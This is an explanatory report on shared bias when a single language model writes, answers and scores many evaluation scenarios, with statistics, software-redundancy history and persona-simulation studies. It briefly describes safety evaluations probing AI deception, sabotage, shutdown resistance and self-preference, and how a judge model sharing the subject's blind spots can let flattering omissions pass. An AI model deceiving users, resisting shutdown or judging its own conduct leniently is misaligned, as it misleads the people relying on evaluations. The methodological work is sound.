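# Shared bias when one AI model generates many evaluation contexts

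## What goes wrong when one model supplies all the contexts?

Researchers now use large language models to produce the material they study, including test scenarios for other AI systems, interviews with imaginary survey respondents, and even whole research papers. A model can produce hundreds of these items within a day at low cost. Researchers then usually treat the items as a sample, take an average and attach a margin of error. Shared bias arises when one model generates every item in the sample. Any error the model repeats across the items also affects the average, and the margin of error does not reflect it.

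### A hundred scenarios

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how readily an AI assistant deceives the people it works for. She has a language model write 100 scenarios in which the assistant would have some reason to deceive, such as a hospital rota with a mistake, a late shipment, or a sales report the boss wants improved. She runs the assistant in each one, and another model scores each transcript for deception from 1 to 10. She reports an average of 2.1, give or take 0.2.

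Each of the 100 scenarios is a *context*, meaning one generated setting in which somebody takes a measurement. A context can also be a simulated study or a persona (a description of a person for a model to answer as). The *generator* writes the context, the *subject* responds in it, and the *judge* scores the response. One model may write the scenarios and score the responses while a second model responds, or one model may fill all three roles.

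*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that starts from a description of a behavior, invents scenarios likely to bring it out, runs them with the model under test, and scores the transcripts. The researchers used it to test 16 models for four behaviors, including sabotage and a tendency to resist shutdown. They built three suites of 100 runs for each pairing of model and behavior. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, devised the scenarios, played the simulated users and tools, and judged the results. In a further study of whether models favor themselves when they should be neutral, Opus 4.1 was also one of the models tested, so in those runs it was generator, subject and judge. It also had the subject's identity when scoring, because the evaluator needed this to recognize self-preference.

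Anthropic's own safety testing has a similar design. Anthropic has tested every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, a related tool in which an "auditor" model simulates the scenarios and a judge model scores them. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that reports the new model's test results, describes about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, with average scores and 95% confidence intervals. The older Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it ran the investigations, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 short scenario descriptions that the investigations started from, so the models did only part of the generator's work. The system card lists seven blind spots of the method, including unrealistic scenarios and too much English, but not the close relationship between the investigator,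 judge and subject models.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), following earlier work by Miller, sets out the usual reasoning behind a margin like the evaluator's 0.2. A model's score on a question combines a part that belongs to the question with some random noise, and the questions are a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The margin expresses how far the average might have moved if the sample had contained other questions from the same population. In the example, that population is the scenarios this particular generator would write, scored by this particular judge. A margin of 0.2 therefore means that another 100 scenarios from the same source would probably give about the same average. This is useful, but it is much less than the evaluator wanted to learn, which was how the assistant treats people.

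Repeating the whole procedure with the same model does not rule out shared bias. Gupta and colleagues ran it three times, and the results mostly varied little between suites. This is decent evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but one model wrote and scored all three suites, so an error common to them would not have widened the error bars.

### One scale or a hundred scales

Suppose a person who weighs 70 kilograms steps 100 times on a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy, with slight variation between readings. The average will be almost exactly 72, with a tiny margin of error. If the same person steps once on each of 100 different scales, some reading heavy and some light, with no common fault, the readings will vary much more. Their average will be near 70, which is more accurate even though the margin of error is wider.

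The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the official international vocabulary of measurement, distinguishes two kinds of error. Systematic error stays constant, or changes predictably, when someone repeats a measurement, and its causes may be unknown. Random error changes unpredictably, and JCGM measures it from the average that an infinite number of repeats would produce. More repeats bring the result closer to that average, but if a scale reads heavy, the average will be too heavy as well.

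*Shared bias* is the part of the error that is the same in every context because one model generated them all. *Context-specific error* is the part that varies, too high in some contexts and too low in others. Averaging over many contexts reduces context-specific error but leaves shared bias unchanged.

Because the evaluator's scenarios differ from each other, a closer comparison is weighing 100 different people on one scale that reads two kilograms too high. The readings range from 50 to 110 kilograms, but that variation comes from the people, so nobody could tell from it that the scale is off.

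*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates by groups of models, traces the pooling of many model answers to the argument for the wisdom of crowds. If the individual errors are unbiased and independent, the error of the pooled answer keeps falling as the crowd grows, and a large crowd can substitute for a better expert. The study found that one model's repeated answers to the same question do scatter independently of each other, but around a wrong value. So even when a researcher samples a model randomly, the answers can share the same error.

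Those wrong centers are shared bias, in the sense used here, if the model errs in the same direction on every question, because averaging over many questions won't remove the errors. If it guesses too high on some questions and too low on others, the errors are context-specific and will cancel out in the average.

Counting the hundred readings of one scale as readings from a hundred scales is an example of pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values that models express, cites this term from Hurlbert for pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent replicates. The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that the hundred readings are equivalent to, and it can be calculated from how strongly their errors are correlated.

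### Why contexts that look different can share a bias

Scenarios about a hospital rota and a late shipment have little in common on the page, but the same language model wrote both. Its weights, the very large set of numbers that training fixes, are the same when it writes scenario 1 and scenario 100. Only the instructions and some randomness in the choice of words differ. The weights reflect the text the model learned from and *post-training*, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, largely by rewarding the answers they prefer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) names these same sources when explaining why the outputs of AI research agents may go wrong together. It adds that agents trained against the same reward model, the program that scores answers during post-training, take on its systematic biases.

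In the example, suppose the generator has learned from fiction and its post-training to associate temptations to deceive with obvious signs, such as a secret memo or a manager who asks outright for a lie. It puts a secret memo in the hospital, warehouse and sales office scenarios. The assistant recognizes the pattern and behaves honestly in all three. The average deception rate is low and its margin of error is narrow, but the evaluation hasn't measured how the assistant behaves when nothing signals a test of honesty. The memo would still turn up if the evaluator asked for 1,000 scenarios or required 50 different industries.

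*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used several models to generate more than 410,000 scenarios that set one value against another, and found that each model's queries had their own style and tended toward certain topics. Gupta and colleagues found similar differences when they asked models for 100 questions on political subjects. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried. An evaluator who had used only one of these models would have had no reason to suspect that the questions were slanted.

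The judge can also add its own bias. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, but consistent scores can still be wrong. They also compared judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, and Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But a rank correlation only compares orderings, so a judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still get a perfect 1. Their other comparison, which sorted scores into low, medium and high bands, is a better check on the level of the scores. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scorer most consistently in the low and high bands. Neither comparison tests for bias in which scenarios the generator wrote.

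Whether the subject's steady inclinations count as error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If she wants to know how deceptive the assistant is, its steady inclination to deceive is what she is trying to measure, and only the generator and the judge can distort the result. If the subject stands in for voters or patients, its own steady inclinations become part of the error, because she wants to learn about those people rather than the model.

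The worst case is probably when the same model generates the scenarios, is tested on them, and judges the responses. For example, a model that does not classify flattering omissions as deception could write no scenarios about them, make such omissions when tested, and let them pass when judging. Its score for this kind of deception would then be close to zero in every context.

Comparing subjects with each other removes any bias that affects them equally, since it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. Anthropic recommends roughly this for its own audit because the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios. But the bias does not always affect both subjects equally. Gupta and colleagues compared a model instructed to grow more and more enthusiastic over a conversation with the same model without the instruction. The two differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the simulated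 user, and by about 6 when the other models did.

Shared errors can also arise because some contexts are hard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models read their teammates in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and counted how often three copies of one model were all wrong about the same teammate. This happened far more often than it would if the errors were independent, but most of the excess came from teammates who were difficult to read. After adjusting for that difficulty, Claude Opus 5.5 still had 1.66 times the expected number of joint errors, while two smaller models had no excess. Three copies that fail together are poor evidence whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy because changing the model does not make a hard case easier.

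### The term "base model"

"Base model" would be a confusing name for the model underlying all this, because in machine learning it already means a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through post-training. An explainer from the University of New Mexico shows how the base and post-trained versions of a small model, Ministral 3 8B, respond to the same message from someone overwhelmed by work. The base version just continues the text, because it was trained only to do that, while the post-trained version behaves like an assistant.

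Shared bias depends on the model that supplies all the contexts, whatever its stage of training. This report calls it the *common model*. It may be a raw base model, but in most of the tests above it is a finished assistant such as Opus 4.1, so its shared bias can come from post-training as much as from the pretraining text.

### Three uses and two questions

The same problem occurs in three kinds of work. The first is simulating people, where a model answers surveys or plays users in place of human participants. Anthropic, for example, had Claude play the users when it tested a model's capacity for political manipulation, and called the result inconclusive partly because real people might react differently. The second is generating tests, where a model writes the scenarios in which researchers examine an AI system, as in the example of the 100 scenarios. The third is simulating research,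 where a model produces whole studies that someone then combines. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that all find a new system safe and all rest on the same unexamined assumption.

The damage depends partly on whether a model's bias persists from one context to the next, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that models' outputs, including their gender biases, shift with surrounding text that is logically irrelevant to the task, and that in a substantial share of cases a correction worked out in one context may not carry over to another. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) measured nine familiar errors of judgment, such as over-optimistic planning, in eight models. With no earlier conversation, the average size of the bias was between 0.34 and 0.44, where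 1 is the maximum. Placing a neutral message before the question changed this by at most 0.10, raising it in seven models and lowering it in one, so most of the bias was present either way. But these figures average the size of the bias and ignore its direction, so they cannot establish that a model leans the same way in every scenario.

If a bias persists, an evaluator might be able to detect it using only the shared model's output. She can run an invariance check, which means rewording her scenarios and moving them to other settings to see whether the result holds. Or she may need an independent comparison from outside the model, such as human data or a known outcome.

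## How far does assuming independence understate the uncertainty?

The larger the shared bias is relative to the spread between scenarios, the more the evaluator's margin of 0.2 understates her real uncertainty.

### The error model

Write the score in context k as

sₖ = θ + b + uₖ

Here θ (theta) is the true value the evaluator wants to estimate, b is the shared bias, and uₖ is the context-specific error. This error includes both noise and real differences between scenarios. For example, a hospital rota may tempt the assistant more than a late shipment does.

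When she averages the scores from all N contexts, θ and b come through unchanged while the uₖ partly cancel. Her average therefore misses the truth by b + ū, where ū is the mean of the context-specific errors. To find the typical size of the miss, square it and take the expected value. The square has three parts: b², ū² and 2bū. The last averages out to zero if the context-specific errors average zero and have nothing to do with b. If they are also independent of each other, ū² averages Var(u)/N, where Var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. And b² averages Var(b), provided that b averages zero over all the models she might have used. So

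expected squared error = Var(b) + Var(u)/N

More contexts shrink the second term and do nothing to the first.

The evaluator used one model, whose bias is fixed, so Var(b) describes how much bias varies across the models she could have picked. If all of those models lean the same way, the proviso about b fails. The expected squared error then also includes the square of their average bias, so it is larger than the formula suggests. Replacing the mean with a more robust estimator won't remove the shared bias. As *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* points out, a median or a trimmed mean also goes up by two when every input goes up by two.

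### Effective sample size

Two scores from the same model resemble each other because both contain b. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how strongly. It is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part:

ρ = Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(u))

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, because people on the same street tend to give similar answers, and the standard formula goes back to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. N measurements with intraclass correlation ρ are worth

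N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. To get this from the error model, take the expected squared error of a single score, Var(b) + Var(u), and divide it by the expected squared error of the average.

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, a million contexts are worth no more than five independent ones, each from a different model with its own unrelated bias. Repeated ratings of the same item have a similar limit. For the most correlated model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective sample size from 1.116 to 1.123, and the limit was 1.130.

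### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator scores deception from 0 to 1 in 100 scenarios. In this invented example, the shared bias has a standard deviation of 0.05 over possible models, and the context-specific error has a standard deviation of 0.10. Then ρ = 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2, and N_eff = 100/20.8, or about 4.8. The expected squared error of her average is 0.0025 + 0.0001 = 0.0026, so the typical error is √0.0026, or about 0.051.

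But she can't see b. She sees only 100 scores with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so she divides that by the square root of 100 and reports a standard error of 0.010, about a fifth of the true standard error of 0.051. If she uses 1,000 scenarios, the standard error she reports will drop to 0.003, while the true one will drop only to 0.050.

A computer simulation can confirm the 0.051 if each run represents one whole evaluation, with b drawn once and added to all 100 contexts. An easy mistake is to draw a new b for every context. That simulates an evaluation in which a different model wrote each context, so it won't reproduce the 0.051.

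```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
runs, N = 10_000, 100
u = rng.normal(0, 0.10, size=(runs, N))

# Correct: one b per run, held across all N contexts
b = rng.normal(0, 0.05, size=(runs, 1))
print((b + u).mean(axis=1).std())    # about 0.051

# Wrong: a new b for every context
b = rng.normal(0, 0.05, size=(runs, N))
print((b + u).mean(axis=1).std())    # about 0.011
```

The two versions differ only in whether the second dimension of b is 1 or N. The mistake is a nasty one because 0.011 is so close to the 0.010 she got from her data that she would probably take the simulation as confirmation.

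### Why her own scores can't reveal the shared bias

She can't estimate Var(b) from the 100 scores, and collecting more wouldn't help. Subtracting the average from each score cancels both θ and b and leaves uₖ − ū, so the spread of the scores doesn't depend on either. The average contains θ and b only as a sum, so a fairly honest assistant with a harsh judge can produce the same data as a less honest assistant with an accurate judge.

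The table below gives five situations that she could not tell apart. In each one, she has 100 scores with a standard deviation of 0.10 and reports a standard error of 0.010. The last column assumes that both kinds of error are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of b | ρ | Effective sample size | True typical error | How often her "95%" interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.010 | 95% |
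| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50.5 | 0.014 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 20.8 | 0.022 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 0.051 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.100 | 15% |

A correlation of 0.01, which would look negligible in most research, halves the effective sample size here because ρ is multiplied by N − 1. The same correlation therefore has a larger effect in larger samples.

Significance tests have the same flaw, because they divide by the same standard error. In the fourth row, a test at the 5% level would reject a true hypothesis about 70% of the time, and adding scenarios would raise that rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on raw scores from an LLM judge give too many false positives. In one demonstration, the judge's agreement with human raters counted as "substantial", but the test still produced a very significant finding that was entirely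 false. Arawjo's recommended correction needs some human labels, which makes sense if the judge's scores can't reveal its own bias.

### Independent in one sense, correlated in another

Starting a fresh conversation for each scenario keeps anything from carrying over from the last, but the scenarios still come from the same model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which deals with the use of language models in psychology, explains why this matters. Answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's distribution of outputs, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are. A researcher who counts them as separate participants gets confidence intervals that are too narrow.

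Both statements can be true because independence depends on what is held fixed. The clearest treatment of this comes from software engineering in the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the versions vote on every output. If each version fails independently on one input in a thousand, two given versions will fail together on one input in a million.

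Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when that calculation holds. They imagined picking programmers at random from a large population, and defined an input's difficulty, d, as the proportion of that population who would write a program that fails on it. On a fixed input, two randomly chosen versions fail independently, so both fail with probability d². But software in use receives many different inputs, so the overall probability that both fail is the average of d² over all of them. That average exceeds the square of the average d by exactly the variance of d. Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard.

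Their illustration uses two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so assuming independence gives a 0.25 probability of two tails. The actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26. The coins are correlated only because they share a condition that the observer hasn't taken into account, not because one affects the other.

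The gap can be huge for rare failures, even though a difference of 0.01 seems harmless. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000. On 98.98% of the inputs, none of the programs fail, and even on the hardest inputs only a tenth of them do. Two such programs would fail together well over a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Getting the failure rate of a voting system below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, but an engineer who assumed independence would order five.

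An evaluator who generates every context with one model is like somebody who picks one condition and then tosses the coin 10,000 times, with the model as the condition. The tosses are independent given the condition, so the share of tails will be very near 0.4 or very near 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.005. Either result is about 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5. The estimation questions in *Shared Item-Level Error* show the same pattern. A model's repeated answers scattered independently on any one question, but their errors correlated at 0.906 across all the questions.

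### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately by real programmers fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine a specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The tests were different for each program so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. This left 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

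Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked every output against a much-tested reference program. Twenty-three programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. By their test statistic, the count of 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts, which implies an expected count of only about 126.

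The shared mistakes spanned both universities, and about half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when the task required comparing the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

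The result supports only a narrow conclusion, because the statistical test assumed that each program had the same chance of failing on every input. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that programs will fail this test whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers have no habits in common beyond finding the same inputs hard. Knight and Leveson suggested uneven difficulty as one explanation and limited their conclusion to the one application they had studied.

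In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification with five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

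Voting still helped a good deal. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three only 419 times. This pattern makes sense if voting removes faults unique to one program and keeps those shared by at least two of the three. Averaging has a similar effect in the error model, where it reduces individual errors but keeps the shared one.

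Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems and compared the reliability gained by voting with the gain that independent failures would have given. Groups of three and five programs achieved 0.43 and 0.44 of the gain under independence. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24, so adding two more programs from the same model did not bring the group any closer to that gain. This baseline also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the shortfall must come from difficulty. For this reason, Nogueira and colleagues analyzed edge cases separately, and found that the programs failed together more than expected on both ordinary tests and edge cases.

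### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, explains why voting should work. Suppose each member of a jury answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and the members vote independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. For an odd number N of members, the probability that the majority is right is the chance of more than N/2 successes in N independent trials. With p = 0.6, a jury of three is right 65% of the time, a jury of nine 73%, and a jury of 101 about 98%.

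The theorem appeals to anyone with cheap access to a mediocre judge, because it seems to show that many mediocre votes can be combined into a reliable verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the appeal of panels of AI judges to this reasoning, but the panel it studied was worth only about two independent votes.

This result depends on the independence premise. Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.2 on the other 20%, the misleading ones. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, as before, and we can assume that the judges vote independently on any given question. A jury of 101 judges will now get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. Adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely on the misleading questions.

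Shared errors can limit the benefit of adding votes, and can even make the majority less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee give a case in which 60% of the programs fail on a small set of inputs and none fail on anything else. A single program then does better than a vote among three, and the vote gets less reliable with each pair of programs added. By the same logic, if a judge model is usually wrong about whether some behavior counts as deception, the majority of 101 answers will be wrong more often than a single answer.

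### What clustered standard errors can and cannot fix

A standard correction for correlated test questions deals with part of the problem. Test writers often produce questions in batches, such as several about one passage of text, or many versions of one template with different names and numbers. Questions from the same batch tend to be easy or hard together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such cases, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same batch, or cluster, the method multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. It then adds up these products, divides by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the usual squared standard error. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

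Assuming independence can understate the uncertainty by a large amount. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points without that assumption. On a set of mathematics questions in several languages, it nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62.

Researchers who generate contexts from templates have begun to cluster their standard errors. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests whether language models share human illusions about time, built 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates and clustered by template. *GYROval* more simply averaged its repeated runs before doing any statistics. It has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model, and treating every run as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) offers a way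 to infer clusters from how similar the prompts are in meaning when nobody has recorded which prompts belong together.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varied between draws of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ordinary confidence interval hardly changed in width, and the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustering, raised that share to 85%. Ten clusters are too few to estimate reliably how much clusters differ.

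Clustered standard errors don't account for a bias shared by all the clusters. If the evaluator wrote ten templates and had the generator fill in each one ten times, clustering would correctly widen her interval for whatever the ten versions of a template have in common. But Miller's method assumes that the clusters themselves are independent draws, and here one model filled in all of them and perhaps one judge scored them. The bias b shifts every score and the overall average by the same amount, so it cancels out of the distances from the average that the formula uses and doesn't widen the interval.

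Treating all 100 contexts as a single cluster, because they share a source, would absurdly shrink the standard error in the worked example from 0.010 to about 0.001. The distances from the average sum to zero by definition, so the products for all the pairs cancel almost all of the original squared standard error. Qiu encountered the single-cluster problem in practice with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository, resampling repositories gave the same 40 tasks every time, and none of the resulting intervals contained the right answer.

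Qiu estimated the missing variance from separate data. For the mathematics problems, a pilot sample built from 15 other questions gave an estimate of ρ, and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. The pilot worked because it contained several templates, so the differences between them could be measured. A pilot for shared bias would likewise need several models whose errors are not all the same, or some human data to compare the scores with. Another hundred scenarios from the same generator would only improve the estimate of Var(u), which was already good enough.

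## Does one model's bias survive a change of prompt or persona?

An evaluator with only one model can still ask it the same question many times, reword the question, have the model answer as a nurse in Ohio or a farmer in Texas, or embed the question in a different task. If the bias changed at random each time, it would be part of the context-specific error, and averaging would shrink it. Some biases do change this way, at least partly, but others barely change.

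### Thirty answers that are barely better than one

The easiest variation is to ask the same question again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, by Carolina Fortuna and Blaž Bertalanič, tests this on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, usually by multiplying rough guesses. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1. Depending on the model, a single answer came within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of the questions, and missed by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%.

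Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into the model's average error over all questions, its extra error on the particular question, and a remainder specific to the single answer. Suppose the true value is 10,000 and a model's answers cluster around a million. On a base-10 log scale, the model's error on that question is +2. An answer of two million adds another 0.3, and an answer of 500,000 subtracts 0.3. Thirty answers will average very close to a million, which is still a hundred times too high.

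In the median model, the question-level part made up 0.906 of the error variance, which is the correlation given earlier. Averaging thirty answers therefore cut the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. To simulate answers that are independent and unbiased on each question, Fortuna and Bertalanič kept the size of every error but gave it a random sign. Averaging thirty of these simulated answers cut the error by 74% to 79%.

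Averaging helped more when a model's answers to the same question varied a lot. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, averaging cut the error of gpt-oss-20b by 21.7%, compared with 2.1% for the median model. The reduction was larger for gpt-oss-20b because an unusually small share of its error was common to all its answers to a question.

If a judge's scores behave like these estimates, the evaluator will learn almost nothing new by running every scenario thirty times. Averaging over 100 different scenarios leaves only the model's average error over all questions, so the 0.906 share doesn't apply there. All 15 models overestimated on average, ten of them by more than chance could easily explain.

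Rewording the prompt reduced the bias but left well over half of it in place. Six of the models answered under two prompts. The original asked for a best order-of-magnitude estimate, while the revised one told the model to break the quantity into factors and keep track of the powers of ten. With the revised prompt, the average overestimate fell from 0.88 orders of magnitude to 0.55, or from a factor of nearly eight to a factor of about three and a half. Qwen3-8B went from overestimating to slightly underestimating, and Phi-4 hardly changed.

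The choice of questions also affects how much bias is shared. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. These errors partly cancel in a mixed set of questions, but in a set that contains only small quantities they are all overestimates and become shared bias. The same tendency can therefore be context-specific error in one evaluation and shared bias in another, depending on how wide a range of contexts the evaluator uses.

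### Debate, temperature and other attempted cures

Copies of a model repeat its errors, and debate among them did little to correct those errors in a study by Fortuna and Bertalanič. Five copies of a model first answered separately. Each was then shown the others' answers and could revise its own, and this step was repeated once. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the questions. But the question-level error changed by a median of less than 1%. Averaging and debate together improved on a single answer by 2.1%, but required generating fifteen answers instead of one.

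Even that small gain probably didn't come from the discussion. In a separate set of runs, some copies revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. They improved at least as much as the copies that debated, and their disagreement nearly doubled. Exposure to other answers seems to produce the agreement, and a second look at the problem seems to produce the gain. Anyone who reads unanimity after a debate as a sign of accuracy would be badly misled. (A software fault garbled some of the answers that the copies saw, but the result was the same without the affected teams.)

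Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, reduces agreement among its answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread of answers more than quadrupled. But the answers still centered on much the same wrong value, and the error of a ten-member team changed by about 1% at most.

Giving each team member a different method looked more promising. One compared the quantity with something familiar, another set upper and lower bounds, and a third worked backward from the units. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for having tested six such changes to the prompt. In another change, the models only listed the factors, and a calculator multiplied them. This made the estimates much worse, raising the share of answers wrong by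 a factor of more than 100 from about 52% to 67%. The errors therefore came mainly from choosing the wrong factors, or the wrong values for them, rather than from slips in multiplication.

Mixing models helped more reliably. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. Different models' errors are also correlated, which limits the gain, and none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. An evaluator who knew which model was most accurate would do just as well to use it alone. Evaluators often don't know, and a mixture gives them some protection against picking a bad model.

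Two other methods had some success without aiming for more varied answers. Skipping one middle layer of a model's network cut its team's error by about 11%, but the trial covered only one model and 150 questions. A simple correction learned from questions with known answers removed the models' overall bias but did not change their errors on individual questions.

These experiments can't show where the errors come from. A faulty answer key is one obvious possibility, because if the key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer will seem to share an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions where the models agreed closely with each other and differed from the key by a factor of at least about 30. They found 29 among the 529. Only four had a value they could check independently, and the models were right all four times. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 lowered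 the models' average shared error by just 5.3%, so the key explains little of it. Similar training text or something about the questions themselves could explain the rest.

The models Fortuna and Bertalanič tested had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning. Frontier models would surely answer many of these questions better, but none were tested, so it is an open question whether their remaining errors are just as likely to persist when the prompt or persona changes.

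### A million invented Americans

Researchers who simulate survey respondents vary the context more drastically by giving the model a persona, such as a 60-year-old woman in Alabama or a 27-year-old data analyst in New York. The method is appealing because a thousand personas should give a thousand points of view.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using about a million personas from six open models. The personas had four levels of detail. The first contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without a language model. At the second level, a model added facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed lists. At the third, it also added subjective traits in its own words, including political affiliation and favorite pastimes. At the fourth, it wrote a free description of the whole person.

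A model then answered questions as each persona, including how it would vote for president. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the census-only personas came closest to the actual 2024 result. As the amount of model-written detail grew, the simulated vote shifted toward the Democrats, and at the most detailed level every state voted Democratic. The simulated elections of 2016 and 2020 shifted the same way, although those results were presumably in the models' training data. Li and colleagues also tried several prompts urging the answering model to be neutral and saw no substantial difference.

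The extra detail was meant to make the personas more diverse, and it appeared to, but the descriptions also shared a tone. They became more positive as the model wrote more of their content, with many mentions of love, pride, family and community and hardly any of hardship. Answers shifted in similar ways on questions outside politics. Personas with more model-written detail preferred an expensive green car to a cheap ordinary one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the personas' answers changed but not that they became less accurate.

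When one model writes the personas and also answers as them, the bias could come from either step. Li and colleagues separated the two steps by having each model answer as personas written by the other models, and the same bias appeared. For any one answering model, the census-only and model-written personas differ only in their profile text, so a change in its votes must come from that text. An evaluation that uses a second model as the subject is therefore still biased by what the first model wrote.

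Li and colleagues call the bias universal, which seems too strong. They found an exception in the chat model Yi-34B, whose simulation of the 2020 election leaned heavily to the right.

### The same personas with GPT-4.1

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026) later reused the personas with a different answering model. GPT-4.1 voted in the 2024 election as personas from nine states, with 1,000 per state at each of two levels of detail. With the census-only personas, it picked the right winner in every state except Nevada, a much better result than a Democratic sweep. With the personas to which Llama 3.1 70B had added facts such as income, education and household language, it was right in only five states. The Democratic share rose in all nine, even though the added facts included no political views.

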